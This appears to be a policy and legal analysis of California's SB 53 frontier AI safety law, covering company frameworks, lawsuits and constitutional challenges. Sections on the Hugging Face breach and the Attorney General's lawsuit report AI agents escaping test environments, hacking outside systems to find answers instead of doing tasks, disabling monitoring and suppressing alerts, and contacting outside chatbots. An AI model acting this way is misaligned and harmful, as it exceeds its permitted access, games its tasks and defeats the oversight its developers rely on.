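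Companies' positions on the bill support both theories of how strict rules spread. Anthropic backed it and said mandatory disclosure would create a level playing field. In this, Anthropic resembles Vogel's exporters, who want their rivals to bear a cost they have already paid. The San Francisco Standard reported that Meta, Google's parent Alphabet and OpenAI lobbied against the bill and said they preferred uniform federal rules. If they follow SB 53 nationwide anyway, they will fit Bradford's account better.

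Supporters of the law argue that its main purpose is to produce evidence. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) says the law lets companies design their own safety practices, because they have much of the technical expertise, while governments check their claims. This is a reasonable way to start regulating a technology that changes quickly. The checking is the weaker part so far, and the report says California needs to strengthen its ability to evaluate models and get enough information about serious incidents. One of the report's authors has since joined Anthropic.

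Events in 2026 made the second problem obvious. In July, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reports that advocates of stricter regulation want to lower SB 53's reporting threshold to cover more incidents of this kind. In November, the Attorney General sued OpenAI over the attack, alleging a public nuisance and unfair competition, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*.

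### What California has added and proposed

In September 2026 Newsom signed two laws on checking AI systems. SB 813 sets up a framework for independent verification organisations, which assess AI systems for safety. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence and transparency, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). Neither law seems to require frontier developers to be audited. On 18 September Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend how the law could require independent checks of companies' frameworks, which suggests that it does not already require them.

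The agencies' report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, drew on advice from four outside experts. Newsom presented its recommendations on 18 November. They would replace much of SB 53's reliance on companies' own standards:

| Subject | SB 53 | Recommendation of November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety standard | Each large developer writes its own | The state sets a minimum |
| Outside checks | The developer describes how it uses them | State-licensed auditors test models throughout development |
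| Incident reports | Usually within 15 days, and mostly after actual harm | Usually within 48 hours, including loss of control without harm |
| Emergency shutdown | No requirement | Developers prove they can shut models down; the state may order it |
| Use of AI to develop AI | Part of internal-use risk | Developers disclose the computing power used; the state may cap it |
| Whistleblowers | Employees who handle safety risks | Contractors and former employees too |

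These are proposals, and SB 53's 15-day deadline and definition of catastrophic risk remained in force in November. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that legislators could introduce bills from 7 December. The panel also suggested that state officials might assign auditors to companies. An employee of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had told a state Senate hearing that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the laboratories.

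Most of these measures would be at least as hard to confine to California as SB 53's. A safety test during training changes the only model the company has. A company could respond to a shutdown order by cutting off only Californian users. But the Arabic-language newspaper Al Bayan reports that the proposed shutdown plans would also cover stopping training and disabling autonomous agents, which would affect users everywhere. The same article says the state's report concedes that models already running on independent outside servers are hard to disable, which is a serious gap for open-weight models.

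The cap on using AI to develop AI would be the hardest test of California's influence. A company does this research once for all its customers, so it could not limit its compliance to California. But the cap could make a company lose its lead over competitors, which may matter more to it than all its Californian sales. Unlike SB 53, the cap might therefore give companies a good reason to leave, and research is easier to move than customers. The effect would depend largely on whether the final law applied to any developer that sells in California or only to research done there.

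The cap may not last that long. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work for incident reporting and shutdown powers, but Wiblin notes that Becerra's response to the report did not mention the cap. Wiblin also explains that an ordinary law passed in 2027 would take effect in January 2028. Legislators could make it effective immediately with a two-thirds vote in both houses, or pass it by simple majority in a special session, in which case it would take effect about three months after the session ends. The ordinary route would give a company several months to move its research out of California.

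## What frontier AI developers did in the law's first year

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, a year before New York's frontier AI law was due to start. CIO Dive reported around the end of May that Illinois's bill was still waiting for the governor's signature. For roughly the first five months of 2026, then, California was the only state that required large developers to publish a frontier AI framework and follow it. The companies' conduct in those months is the nearest thing to a test of one state acting alone.

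Other pressures make it hard to isolate the law's effect in its first year. The companies already had voluntary safety policies, some had signed a European Union (EU) code that calls for similar documents, and all of them could anticipate New York's law. After July, the Hugging Face breach brought pressure from outside California too. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* describes one joint demand. In late September, the heads of the largest AI companies signed voluntary safety standards with President Trump, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. Evidence from the first half of the year is therefore a better guide to the law's effect than evidence from the second.

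### What the companies published

Anthropic announced its Frontier Compliance Framework on 19 December 2025, thirteen days before the law took effect. It was the first major AI company to explain how it would comply, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). The framework covers cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, sabotage by AI systems and loss of control, and describes how the company grades its models' abilities, protects their weights and responds to incidents. Anthropic said much of the framework had evolved from practices the company had followed for years, including its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary document from 2023.

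xAI, which makes the Grok models, dated its framework 30 December. In it, xAI (2025) stated that the document complied with SB 53 and copied out the law's definition of catastrophic risk. The company also set two numerical conditions for releasing a model. The model had to answer fewer than one in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and it had to be dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether a model lies under pressure. A model with a dishonesty rate of 49 per cent would have passed, so the second condition did not ask for much.

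OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework on 28 May 2026, almost five months after the law took effect. The framework refers to both SB 53 and the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary guide to complying with the EU's AI Act (OpenAI 2026). OpenAI said its Preparedness Framework, first published in 2023, remained the foundation of its approach.

| Company and document | Date | Main legal reference | Relation to earlier policy |
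|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Frontier Compliance Framework | 19 December 2025 | SB 53 | Separate from its voluntary policy, which continues |
| xAI, Frontier AI Framework | 30 December 2025 | SB 53 | Updates an earlier framework |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | 28 May 2026 | SB 53 and the EU code | Draws on its voluntary policy, which continues |
| xAI, revised framework | 30 June 2026 | EU code | Replaces the December text |

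Google published its first framework in May 2024 and Meta published its first in February 2025, both before California passed SB 53, so anything they issued for the law in 2026 would be a revision.

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI limited its announced commitments to Californian users or to models trained in California, and xAI's safeguards have no geographic limit either. xAI chose not to vary its product by state, even though it can vary it by type of customer. In December it reserved the right to give vetted customers, such as safety auditors, answers to dangerous questions that its models would refuse from anyone else. In June it added that consumers and businesses might get different features.

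xAI's December framework also lets its employees report breaches anonymously and promises to protect them from retaliation. That promise covers all staff, wherever they work, although SB 53's whistleblower rules are the easiest of its duties to confine to California. It is a small sign that even a divisible duty can spread, but xAI might have offered the channel without the law.

This all fits the cost model, which predicts that companies will use a single national version when an extra customer adds nothing to the cost of complying. It does not prove that SB 53 caused these policies, because a company writing a voluntary policy would also have written it for all its users.

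### xAI's change of framework

On 30 June, xAI (2026) adopted a framework that is stricter in some ways than its December framework. It commits xAI to a risk evaluation before any public release and a full assessment at least once a year. For cyberattacks, xAI had previously relied on a general policy of refusing criminal requests, because outside tests found its models less capable than a human professional. It now adds special training, filters and monitoring.

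But the criteria for release no longer include the two numerical conditions. Instead, xAI says that risks must be "acceptable" and that it will apply "appropriate safety margins". The Attorney General could have tested whether a model answered more than one in 20 restricted questions. It's hard to see how anyone outside xAI could test whether a model meets the new criteria.

SB 53 does not clearly prevent this. Mondaq's *California Enacts SB-53* explains that a framework must describe the thresholds a company uses to judge whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk. The law doesn't say that the thresholds must be numbers. A company that makes a material change to its framework must publish a justification within 30 days. No justification accompanies xAI's new release criteria, though the company may have given one elsewhere.

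xAI also changed its vocabulary, from "catastrophic risk", SB 53's term, in December to "systemic risk", the EU's term, in June. In the June text, footnotes to the introduction and to the section on identifying risks cite the EU code, while the section on incident reporting refers only to "applicable laws and regulations". If xAI now follows the June text in Texas and Ohio, Californian law may have influenced that text less than European law did.

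### How much of this SB 53 caused

The companies would have had safety frameworks without California. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI pledged to publish frameworks for severe risks before the next summit, in February 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic already had theirs, Google had published one days before the Seoul summit, and Meta's framework and a draft from xAI came out in February 2025. A developer publishing its first framework after SB 53 would have been the most convincing sign of the law's influence, but all five had already published at least a draft.

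The documents from December 2025 are better evidence of the law's effect. Two companies published them within two weeks of the law taking effect and linked them to SB 53. The other explanations don't fit that timing well, because the Seoul deadline had passed ten months earlier, the EU code had come out in July, and New York's law would not take effect for another year. SB 53 almost certainly caused the two documents to appear when they did. Its effect on the companies' practices is less certain, because Anthropic presented its document largely as a description of what it was already doing.

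The EU is a serious rival explanation for the documents of May and June 2026. OpenAI had signed the EU code in the summer of 2025, according to CIO Dive. OpenAI's framework and xAI's revised framework both cover harmful manipulation, the use of a model's persuasive abilities in ways that could cause large-scale harm. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk does not include manipulation. xAI credits the term to the EU code in a footnote and had not treated manipulation as a separate category in December. The AI Act also allowed the European Commission to fine developers of general-purpose models from August 2026, which gave both companies a reason to publish shortly before then.

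The EU's rules explain public disclosure less well. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) notes that SB 53 requires developers to tell the public about a new model, whereas similar duties under the AI Act require them to tell regulators. But a system card can serve as SB 53's transparency report, so a company that has always published thorough system cards might not change them after the law, and an outsider could not tell whether it was still publishing them by choice.

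Laws expected in other states probably had little effect on where the companies applied their frameworks, because a single national version was already the cheapest way to comply with California's law. They could still have influenced the frameworks' content. Anthropic said its framework would serve for "other regulatory requirements" besides SB 53, and a company that wants one document for several laws has reason to meet the strictest requirements among them.

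Customers and the federal government had some influence too. Dion Hinchcliffe, an analyst at The Futurum Group, told CIO Dive that large businesses already preferred suppliers who could show disciplined testing before release. Days before OpenAI published its framework, AI companies were expecting an executive order to set up voluntary federal reviews of new models, but Trump dropped it on the day he was due to sign it.

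Better evidence of SB 53's own influence would be a company making a costly new promise that the EU code does not call for, and keeping it for users outside California. The published documents contain no clear example. Comparing the companies covered by the law with developers just below the $500 million revenue threshold would also help, but there are too few of those developers for a statistical test.

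### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The law's most distinctive effect is to make a company's own framework enforceable, and a dispute in February 2026 offered early evidence of how well this works. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reported that the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, had accused OpenAI of releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required.

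OpenAI had not yet published its Frontier Governance Framework, so the argument was over its Preparedness Framework, which requires special safeguards for models with a high cybersecurity risk. The safeguards are meant to stop those models from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model that OpenAI rated as a high cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project said OpenAI did not appear to have put the safeguards in place before releasing it.

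OpenAI replied that a model needs them only if it combines high cyber risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It said GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown such autonomy in tests and that its internal experts agreed, but admitted that these were substitute tests because it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy. The Midas Project objected that an earlier, less capable OpenAI model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. OpenAI also admitted that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the point in the safety report it released with the model. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, did not find the documents ambiguous.

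The timing of the clarification is the weakest part of OpenAI's defence. SB 53 lets a company amend its framework, but the company must publish and justify the change. If it can instead add a condition in the safety report for the model that would otherwise break the rule, it gets much of the benefit of an amendment without making one. OpenAI could still win in court if a judge thought its reading was reasonable. SB 53 exempts misleading statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, but that exemption would not obviously excuse a failure to follow the framework.

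The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws and would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. The complaint shows that outsiders can use a published framework to accuse a company of breaking the law, which they could not have done in 2025, but it is unclear whether the state will act on the accusation.

OpenAI released only one version of GPT-5.3-Codex, so if California had enforced the disputed promise, any further safeguards would have protected people in every state. But Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, said that SB 53 requires a company only to adopt a plan of its choice, change it as needed, and not violate or lie about it.

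### One document for the law and another for everything else

Anthropic and OpenAI now each have two safety documents, one for legal compliance and one that they describe as going further. Anthropic calls its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary and says it may exceed or differ from what regulators require. OpenAI says its Preparedness Framework includes practices that exceed legal requirements, and that its new compliance framework uses the parts of it that are relevant to specific regulations.

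A company may have innocent reasons to keep its compliance framework separate from its research policy. A regulator wants a document that follows the subjects listed in the statute, and the company may want to revise its research policy without checking each change with lawyers. But separating them could also keep the most demanding promises out of the document that the state can enforce. OpenAI published its compliance framework three and a half months after the Midas Project tried to hold it to the wording of the Preparedness Framework. The timing might be a coincidence, and Anthropic had separated its documents before anybody complained.

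Moving a promise into a voluntary policy would still leave some legal risk. SB 53 also forbids a developer from making materially misleading statements about how it manages catastrophic risk, wherever it makes them. A company that advertised a voluntary safeguard and secretly abandoned it could still break the law. The company would face less risk if it dropped the safeguard openly or had only ever described it as an aim.

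Companies therefore seem to be separating their promises by how legally binding they are, instead of by state. People in Ohio get the same written policies as people in California, but in both states the policy with the most ambitious promises may be the harder one to enforce.

### Did the Hugging Face breach count as an incident?

AI agents escaped while OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a set of tasks that measure how well agents find and exploit software weaknesses. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, Hugging Face's investigators believe the models guessed that its platform might hold the answers and went looking for them instead of doing the tasks. The investigators recovered about 17,600 actions the agents took from 9 to 13 July, a period that included roughly two and a half days inside Hugging Face's systems. The agents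 used one flaw in Hugging Face's software to read stored credentials and another to run their own code. Hugging Face said the only customer content they reached was five datasets apparently linked to cybersecurity tests.

This was the best-known loss of control by an AI developer in SB 53's first year, but it probably did not meet the law's definition of a critical safety incident. Nobody has reported a death or injury from it, and access to five datasets is far below the scale of a catastrophic risk. Without such harm, an incident is reportable only if a model deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls.

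The case on deception could go either way. OpenAI later wrote, in a passage the Los Angeles Times quotes, that capable agents can now "work around technical controls" and "collaborate through unapproved channels". But an agent can work around a control without deceiving the people who set it. The law also excludes behaviour during a test designed to provoke the deception, though that exclusion might not help OpenAI because ExploitGym tests hacking, not lying to one's developer. The state would still have to show that the behaviour revealed a materially higher catastrophic risk.

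A later discovery fits the definition better. In early October, OpenAI reported that agents it was using internally had been able to disable monitoring and suppress its alerts, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). If agents did this outside a test, it would be close to what the legislature described, though far less dramatic than a break-in at another company.

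If the July breach was reportable, OpenAI had 15 days from discovering it to tell California's Office of Emergency Services. It announced the incident publicly on 21 July, so the report would have been due by 5 August at the latest. Incident reports are confidential, so the public can't check whether OpenAI sent one unless the company or the state discloses it. The office's first anonymised summary is not due until 2027. In November 2026, *Trust but Verify* still listed how to sort incident information among the choices California faces in implementing the law. One of that report's writers has since joined the office.

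### OpenAI asks for a stricter law

In August 2026 OpenAI called on California to strengthen SB 53, which it had lobbied against a year earlier. In a LinkedIn post quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, the company called SB 53 an "important foundation for frontier AI safety". OpenAI wanted the law to require developers to monitor models, during training and testing, for behaviour that could get past another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. It also asked for stronger protections against models that circumvent a developer's own security.

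Vogel's theory offers one explanation. After the breach, OpenAI was already adding monitoring and isolating its test environments more thoroughly. Like Vogel's exporters, it would gain from a law that made competitors pay for the same measures. In 2025 OpenAI had looked more like the reluctant firms in Bradford's account.

But OpenAI also had an obvious political reason to support regulation weeks after its models had hacked another company, and its proposal was fairly narrow. It asked for a duty to monitor, which it was already taking on. According to Engadget's report, the post did not call for outside audits or a wider duty to report incidents. An agent that escaped a test without accessing anyone's confidential information would apparently fall outside the proposed definition of a serious incident.

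On 4 September, Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, and the sponsors of the New York and Illinois laws asked the leading AI companies to negotiate a pact on the pace of development, with independent checks, as KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) reported. They said they did not intend the pact to replace legislation, but thought AI would probably advance faster than governments could act.

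### The Attorney General's lawsuit

California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation of the breach and announced a subpoena to OpenAI on 30 September. His statement about the subpoena does not mention SB 53. It cites two newer laws by bill number, one on children's safety with companion chatbots and one on toys that contain chatbots, and says his office is ready to enforce them when they take effect. It refers to other laws only as "California laws".

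California Attorney General Bonta sued on 16 November. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites two state laws on its first page, neither of which was written for AI. One is the Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The other is the public nuisance law, which covers conduct that harms or endangers a whole community or a considerable number of people.

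SB 53 is not a separate claim in the case, but the state could use a breach of it to prove its first claim, because a business practice can be unlawful under the Unfair Competition Law if it breaks another statute. Bonta also alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies" while telling the public that it tested dangerous models under strict control. If those policies were part of its published framework, SB 53 would forbid the same conduct.

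The remedies may explain why Bonta relied on the older laws. When a developer breaks its framework, SB 53 allows the state only a fine of up to $1 million per violation. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, Bonta wants an injunction, the surrender of profits from the alleged misconduct, and penalties of $2,500 per violation from each of the two OpenAI entities. At $5,000 per violation for the pair, 200 violations would equal one maximum fine under SB 53. But an injunction, unlike a fine, would let a judge tell OpenAI how to run its tests.

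Bonta says OpenAI told his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. According to IBTimes UK, OpenAI had publicly reported 27 such incidents by the time he sued, and the larger figure does not mean 80 successful attacks. Most of the incidents probably hurt nobody, so SB 53 would not have required OpenAI to report them unless they involved deception. The public learned the number through an investigation and lawsuit that any state attorney general might have brought under general consumer law, although California was the natural place for them because OpenAI is based in San Francisco.

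The complaint also accuses OpenAI of obstructing the investigation. Bonta says the company answered his subpoenas with blog posts, other public information and a few dozen redacted messages. OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that the company had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a way to identify agents that act against its instructions. He said OpenAI would keep working with the Attorney General, and that the lawsuit seemed to single it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory had found.

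He has a point about the rest of the industry. Anthropic said in July that its Claude models had left their test environments and got into the systems of three outside organisations, as Engadget reported. But that doesn't answer the allegation that OpenAI misled people about its own precautions, which would be wrong whatever its competitors did. No court has yet ruled on any of the claims.

### How one order could change conduct everywhere

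If Bonta wins, a judge could change OpenAI's conduct across the country without the company deciding whether complying nationally is cheaper. In one alleged episode on 20 September, after OpenAI had tightened its security, an agent escaped during a training run and contacted an outside chatbot. Bonta alleges that the company detected this within minutes, but that the run continued for another two hours before human reviewers stepped in. A judge could specifically order OpenAI to make training runs stop automatically when an agent escapes.

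OpenAI could not obey that order only for Californians, because it trains a model once and an escaped agent can attack a computer in any state. The order would resemble the EU's decision to block the merger of General Electric and Honeywell, which also could not apply in only one jurisdiction.

A court order could also require more than SB 53 does, because a judge can set a minimum standard that the company may not later weaken. A company that ignores an injunction risks contempt of court. Giving up Californian customers would not help OpenAI much, because the case is about how it develops models, not whom it sells them to.

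An order against OpenAI would bind only OpenAI. Its competitors might tighten their testing to avoid a similar lawsuit, or they could wait to see how the case ended, which could take years with appeals. A settlement would be quicker and might contain many of the same requirements, but OpenAI would have a say in them.

In November four advocacy groups filed a broader, private lawsuit in San Francisco against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies, asking for an injunction under the Unfair Competition Law. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) lists incidents outside California, including an attempt to hack the University of New Mexico's digital library, a false report to the Philadelphia police and unpaid access to Georgia's vote counts. An injunction against all five would cover much of the American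 frontier industry, but it will be harder to get because the law requires private plaintiffs to show that they themselves lost money or property.

Either lawsuit could succeed without SB 53. If one of them forces OpenAI to change how it tests models nationwide, that will be due more to California's general business law and the company's presence in the state than to the frontier AI law.

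## Legal limits on one state regulating the whole country

California's SB 53 can change what AI companies do in other states only while it remains in force. The US Constitution limits how far one state may regulate business in others, and it protects companies from some requirements to publish information. SB 53 is open to challenge on both grounds, although apparently nobody had sued over it by mid-November 2026.

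### The dormant Commerce Clause

The Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate trade among the states. The Supreme Court has long held that this also restricts the states, even when Congress has not acted. Lawyers call this implied restriction the dormant Commerce Clause. A state law can violate it in three ways.

Courts almost always strike down state laws that discriminate against businesses from other states. In 1978, for example, the Supreme Court struck down a New Jersey law that banned most waste from other states but let New Jersey's own towns keep using the same landfills.

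A state law can also be unconstitutional because it controls business done wholly outside the state. Connecticut required brewers to affirm that their prices there were no higher than their prices in neighboring states, which limited what a brewer could later charge in Massachusetts. The Supreme Court struck down that law in 1989.

Courts can strike down even a law that treats everyone alike if its burden on interstate trade is "clearly excessive" compared with its local benefits. This is the Pike test, from a 1970 case. Arizona had ordered a grower to pack its cantaloupes in Arizona instead of at a plant just across the border in California, so that the boxes would advertise Arizona fruit. The grower would have had to build a packing plant for about $200,000, and the Supreme Court thought the state's interest in the reputation of its melons was too slight to justify that.

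### What the Supreme Court decided about pork

The closest precedent for SB 53 is the U.S. Supreme Court's *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), which concerned Proposition 12, California's ban on selling pork from closely confined sows. California imports almost all its pork, so opponents argued that firms in other states would bear most of the cost, according to Justia's *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). *The Relevance of Ross to Geolocation and the Dormant Commerce Clause* explains that the two groups of producers who sued argued that the law reached outside California by imposing "substantial new costs" on farms elsewhere, and that those costs outweighed any benefit to Californians. They did not claim discrimination, because California farmers had to follow the same rule.

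A lower court had dismissed the case before hearing evidence. The justices therefore had to assume the producers' factual claims were true and decide whether those claims would be enough to win the case.

All nine justices rejected the argument about out-of-state effects. The producers wanted an "almost per se" rule against state laws that in practice control commerce in other states, according to NYU's *Supreme Court Rejects Challenge to California Law Alleged to Burden Out-of-State Industry* (2023). Justice Neil Gorsuch replied that the old price cases had depended on discrimination against other states' businesses or consumers. In a national market, he added, many ordinary state laws affect what people do in other states. So the California effect is not unconstitutional in itself. A state may set conditions for selling to its residents even if firms then change what they do in other states.

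On the Pike test the Court split in an odd way:

| Question | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|
| Can judges weigh costs and benefits like these? | Roberts, Alito, Sotomayor, Kagan, Kavanaugh, Jackson | Gorsuch, Thomas, Barrett |
| Did the producers describe a substantial burden on interstate trade? | Roberts, Alito, Kavanaugh, Jackson, Barrett | Gorsuch, Thomas, Sotomayor, Kagan |

The producers had to win on both questions. A majority agreed with them on each, but only four justices agreed on both, so they lost five to four. Gorsuch thought judges had no neutral way to weigh money lost by some people against moral and health benefits to others. Venable's *Could Texas Ban the Sale of Union-Made Goods?* (2023) points out that this view would in effect have overruled Pike had a majority adopted it. Paul, Weiss' *California Pork Regulations Do Not Violate the Dormant Commerce Clause* reports that Chief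 Justice John Roberts noted that most of the Court still accepted the Pike test.

The producers argued in part that even farmers who did not want to sell to Californians would have to convert their barns, because the industry could not easily trace meat from farm to shop. Two years of sales data later showed that most farms had not converted. A judge who strikes down a law early because of its predicted national burden may be relying on a forecast of de facto adoption that turns out to be wrong.

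The decision leaves much unsettled. During the argument, several justices asked whether a state could ban goods because of the labour conditions under which they were made, such as whether the workers belonged to a union. Venable says a majority never agreed on an answer. Justice Brett Kavanaugh suggested that future challengers might use other parts of the Constitution, including the clause that requires states to respect each other's laws.

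It also matters whether a law sets conditions for sales within a state or directly governs conduct elsewhere. A memo for the American Innovators Network (2025), an industry group, argues that a law that directly governs conduct in other states may still be unconstitutional. The memo cites a later ruling that a state may not control the price of wholly out-of-state transactions, even without discriminating against anyone.

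### Applying the three tests to SB 53

SB 53 should pass the discrimination test easily. It sets the same computing and revenue thresholds for every developer, and several of the companies that cross them are Californian, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. The law is therefore unlikely to be an attempt to protect local firms from outside competitors.

The argument about out-of-state conduct is stronger. Proposition 12 applies to meat sold in California, but SB 53 applies to anyone who trains a large enough model and isn't expressly limited to models that Californians use. It requires large developers to plan for risks from models that only their own staff use, and they may train and run those models entirely in other states. Perault and Ramaswamy work for Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests heavily in AI. In *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI* (2025), published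 a few weeks before Newsom signed SB 53, they argue that Congress should govern the national AI market while states police harmful uses within their borders. SB 53 regulates how companies develop models, which they would leave to Congress.

California's best reply is that a state may regulate companies that do business from offices within it. OpenAI's decisions about testing are made at least partly in California when the people making them work in San Francisco. xAI's suit against Colorado's AI law supports this reply. In it, xAI complains that Colorado is reaching activity elsewhere, and notes that its headquarters are in Palo Alto and that it has no offices in Colorado, according to Baker Botts' *xAI Sues To Enjoin Colorado's AI Act Before June 30 Effective Date* (2026). xAI could not object to a California law on the ground that it has no offices in the state.

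Even Microsoft, which is based outside California, has offices and customers there. A court could exempt a developer that had neither and leave SB 53 in force for everyone else, so that exemption would barely reduce the law's influence. A challenge to California's climate disclosure laws, which also apply to companies based elsewhere, offers the state some further reassurance. Mondaq's *Ninth Circuit Enjoins California Corporate Climate Risk Disclosure Law* reports that the trial judge dismissed the claim about out-of-state effects early in the case.

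Under Pike, the burden looks small because the law mostly requires documents that the companies were already producing in some form. Late amendments reduced the burden further by cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The same amendments barred California cities and counties from regulating frontier models, so companies will not face different local rules within the state.

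Under Pike, courts weigh a law's local benefits against its burden on interstate commerce, so a challenger could also argue that California receives only a small share of SB 53's benefits. If the law reduced the yearly chance of a $1 billion loss by one in a thousand, the expected saving would be $1 million a year nationwide. If losses fell evenly across the population, about $120,000 of that would be California's. California's share of the benefit shrinks as the law protects more people in other states.

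This argument is clever but probably fails. The burden has to be clearly excessive relative to the law's benefits, a court would count deaths as well as money, and nobody can estimate the reduction in risk well enough to show that it is worth less than the paperwork. Sotomayor and Kagan would also want proof of a substantial burden before weighing it against the benefits. A company would have a much better Pike claim if another state passed a law that conflicted with SB 53, because no single national practice could then satisfy both.

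SB 53's modest requirements therefore protect it from legal challenge. The stricter measures that Newsom presented in November would be more vulnerable, especially a cap on using AI to develop AI. If the cap applied to any developer with Californian customers, challengers could make the strongest version of the argument that California was regulating conduct in other states. A cap that applied only to research within California would be safer in court.

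### Making companies publish their safety plans

The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people speak as well as to silence them, and courts extend much of that protection to companies. SB 53 works mainly by making developers publish things, so the First Amendment is probably the more serious threat to it. According to Lawfare, the outcome of a challenge to an AI transparency law can depend on how strictly the court examines the law.

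The easiest standard for a state to meet comes from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). An Ohio lawyer had advertised that clients who lost their cases would owe no legal fees, without mentioning that they might still owe court costs. The Supreme Court held that Ohio could require him to disclose those potential costs. A state may require a business to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about what it sells, if the requirement is reasonably related to preventing deception and isn't unduly burdensome. Later courts have accepted some purposes other than preventing deception.

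Courts usually apply intermediate scrutiny to other rules about commercial speech. The state must show that the rule directly serves a substantial interest and does not go much further than necessary. Outside commercial speech, courts normally apply strict scrutiny to a law that dictates what a company says, and few laws survive it.

California lost a case of this kind in 2024. A state law required large social media companies to report twice a year on whether and how they defined and moderated categories such as hate speech, extremism and disinformation. In *X Corp. v. Bonta*, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, held that these reports were not commercial speech. The reports forced a company to reveal its opinions on contested political subjects, so the court applied strict scrutiny and found that the requirement would probably fail. California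 later agreed not to enforce that part of the law.

A developer could argue that SB 53's framework is the same sort of thing. The statute supplies a loaded term, "catastrophic risk", and requires the company to explain publicly how it assesses and manages that risk. Scientists disagree about how likely some of these risks are, yet a company that considers loss of control unrealistic must still publish a plan for it.

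But the comparison has weaknesses. The social media law required companies to disclose their attitude to other people's political speech. SB 53 requires a company to disclose what it does to make its own product safe, which is closer to what a customer might want to know before buying. The company also writes the framework itself. Other disclosures under SB 53 are plainly factual, such as a model's release date and supported languages, and would be hard to challenge even if the framework requirement were struck down. The late amendments also helped by moving the risk assessments for internally used models out of public disclosure and into confidential summaries for the state.

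Litigation over California's climate laws suggests where its frontier AI law may be vulnerable. SB 253 requires large companies to report their greenhouse gas emissions, and SB 261 requires them to describe the financial risks they face from climate change. On 18 November 2025 the Ninth Circuit blocked SB 261 pending appeal but not SB 253, and gave no reasons, according to Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Enjoins Enforcement of California Climate Disclosure Law SB 261* (2025). FBT Gibbons' *Ninth Circuit Pauses SB 261 Climate Risk Reporting* infers that the judges were more concerned about requiring narrative disclosures than numerical ones. If so, the same concern may apply to frontier AI frameworks, which are almost entirely narrative.

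If a court struck down the duty to publish a framework, it might leave in place the duties to report incidents and protect whistleblowers, and perhaps even a duty to write a framework and follow it. But customers, journalists and people in other states could no longer see what the company had promised, and outsiders could not have made a complaint like the one about GPT-5.3-Codex.

### xAI's suit over training data

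The case most likely to settle how courts treat these laws is xAI's suit to block a different California statute, AB 2013. Since 1 January 2026, that statute has required developers of generative AI systems available in California to publish high-level summaries of their training data. xAI argues that it compels speech in violation of the First Amendment and makes the company give up trade secrets in violation of the Fifth Amendment's protection of property (Sokhansanj, 2026, *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*).

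In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continued. The judge treated the summaries as commercial speech because they help people choose between models, according to the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2026). The judge applied intermediate scrutiny and found the law likely to survive. The trade secrets claim failed at this stage because xAI described its secrets too generally, according to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law*. For example, xAI had not shown how its data-cleaning methods differed from its competitors'.

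xAI appealed, and the Ninth Circuit heard the case on 18 November. The judges seemed sceptical of xAI's position and cited the court's recent decisions upholding disclosure laws on drug prices and climate change, as Atkins (2026), in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*, reported. Judges' questions are an imperfect guide to their rulings, but those decisions suggest that the court has become friendlier to disclosure laws than *X Corp.* implied.

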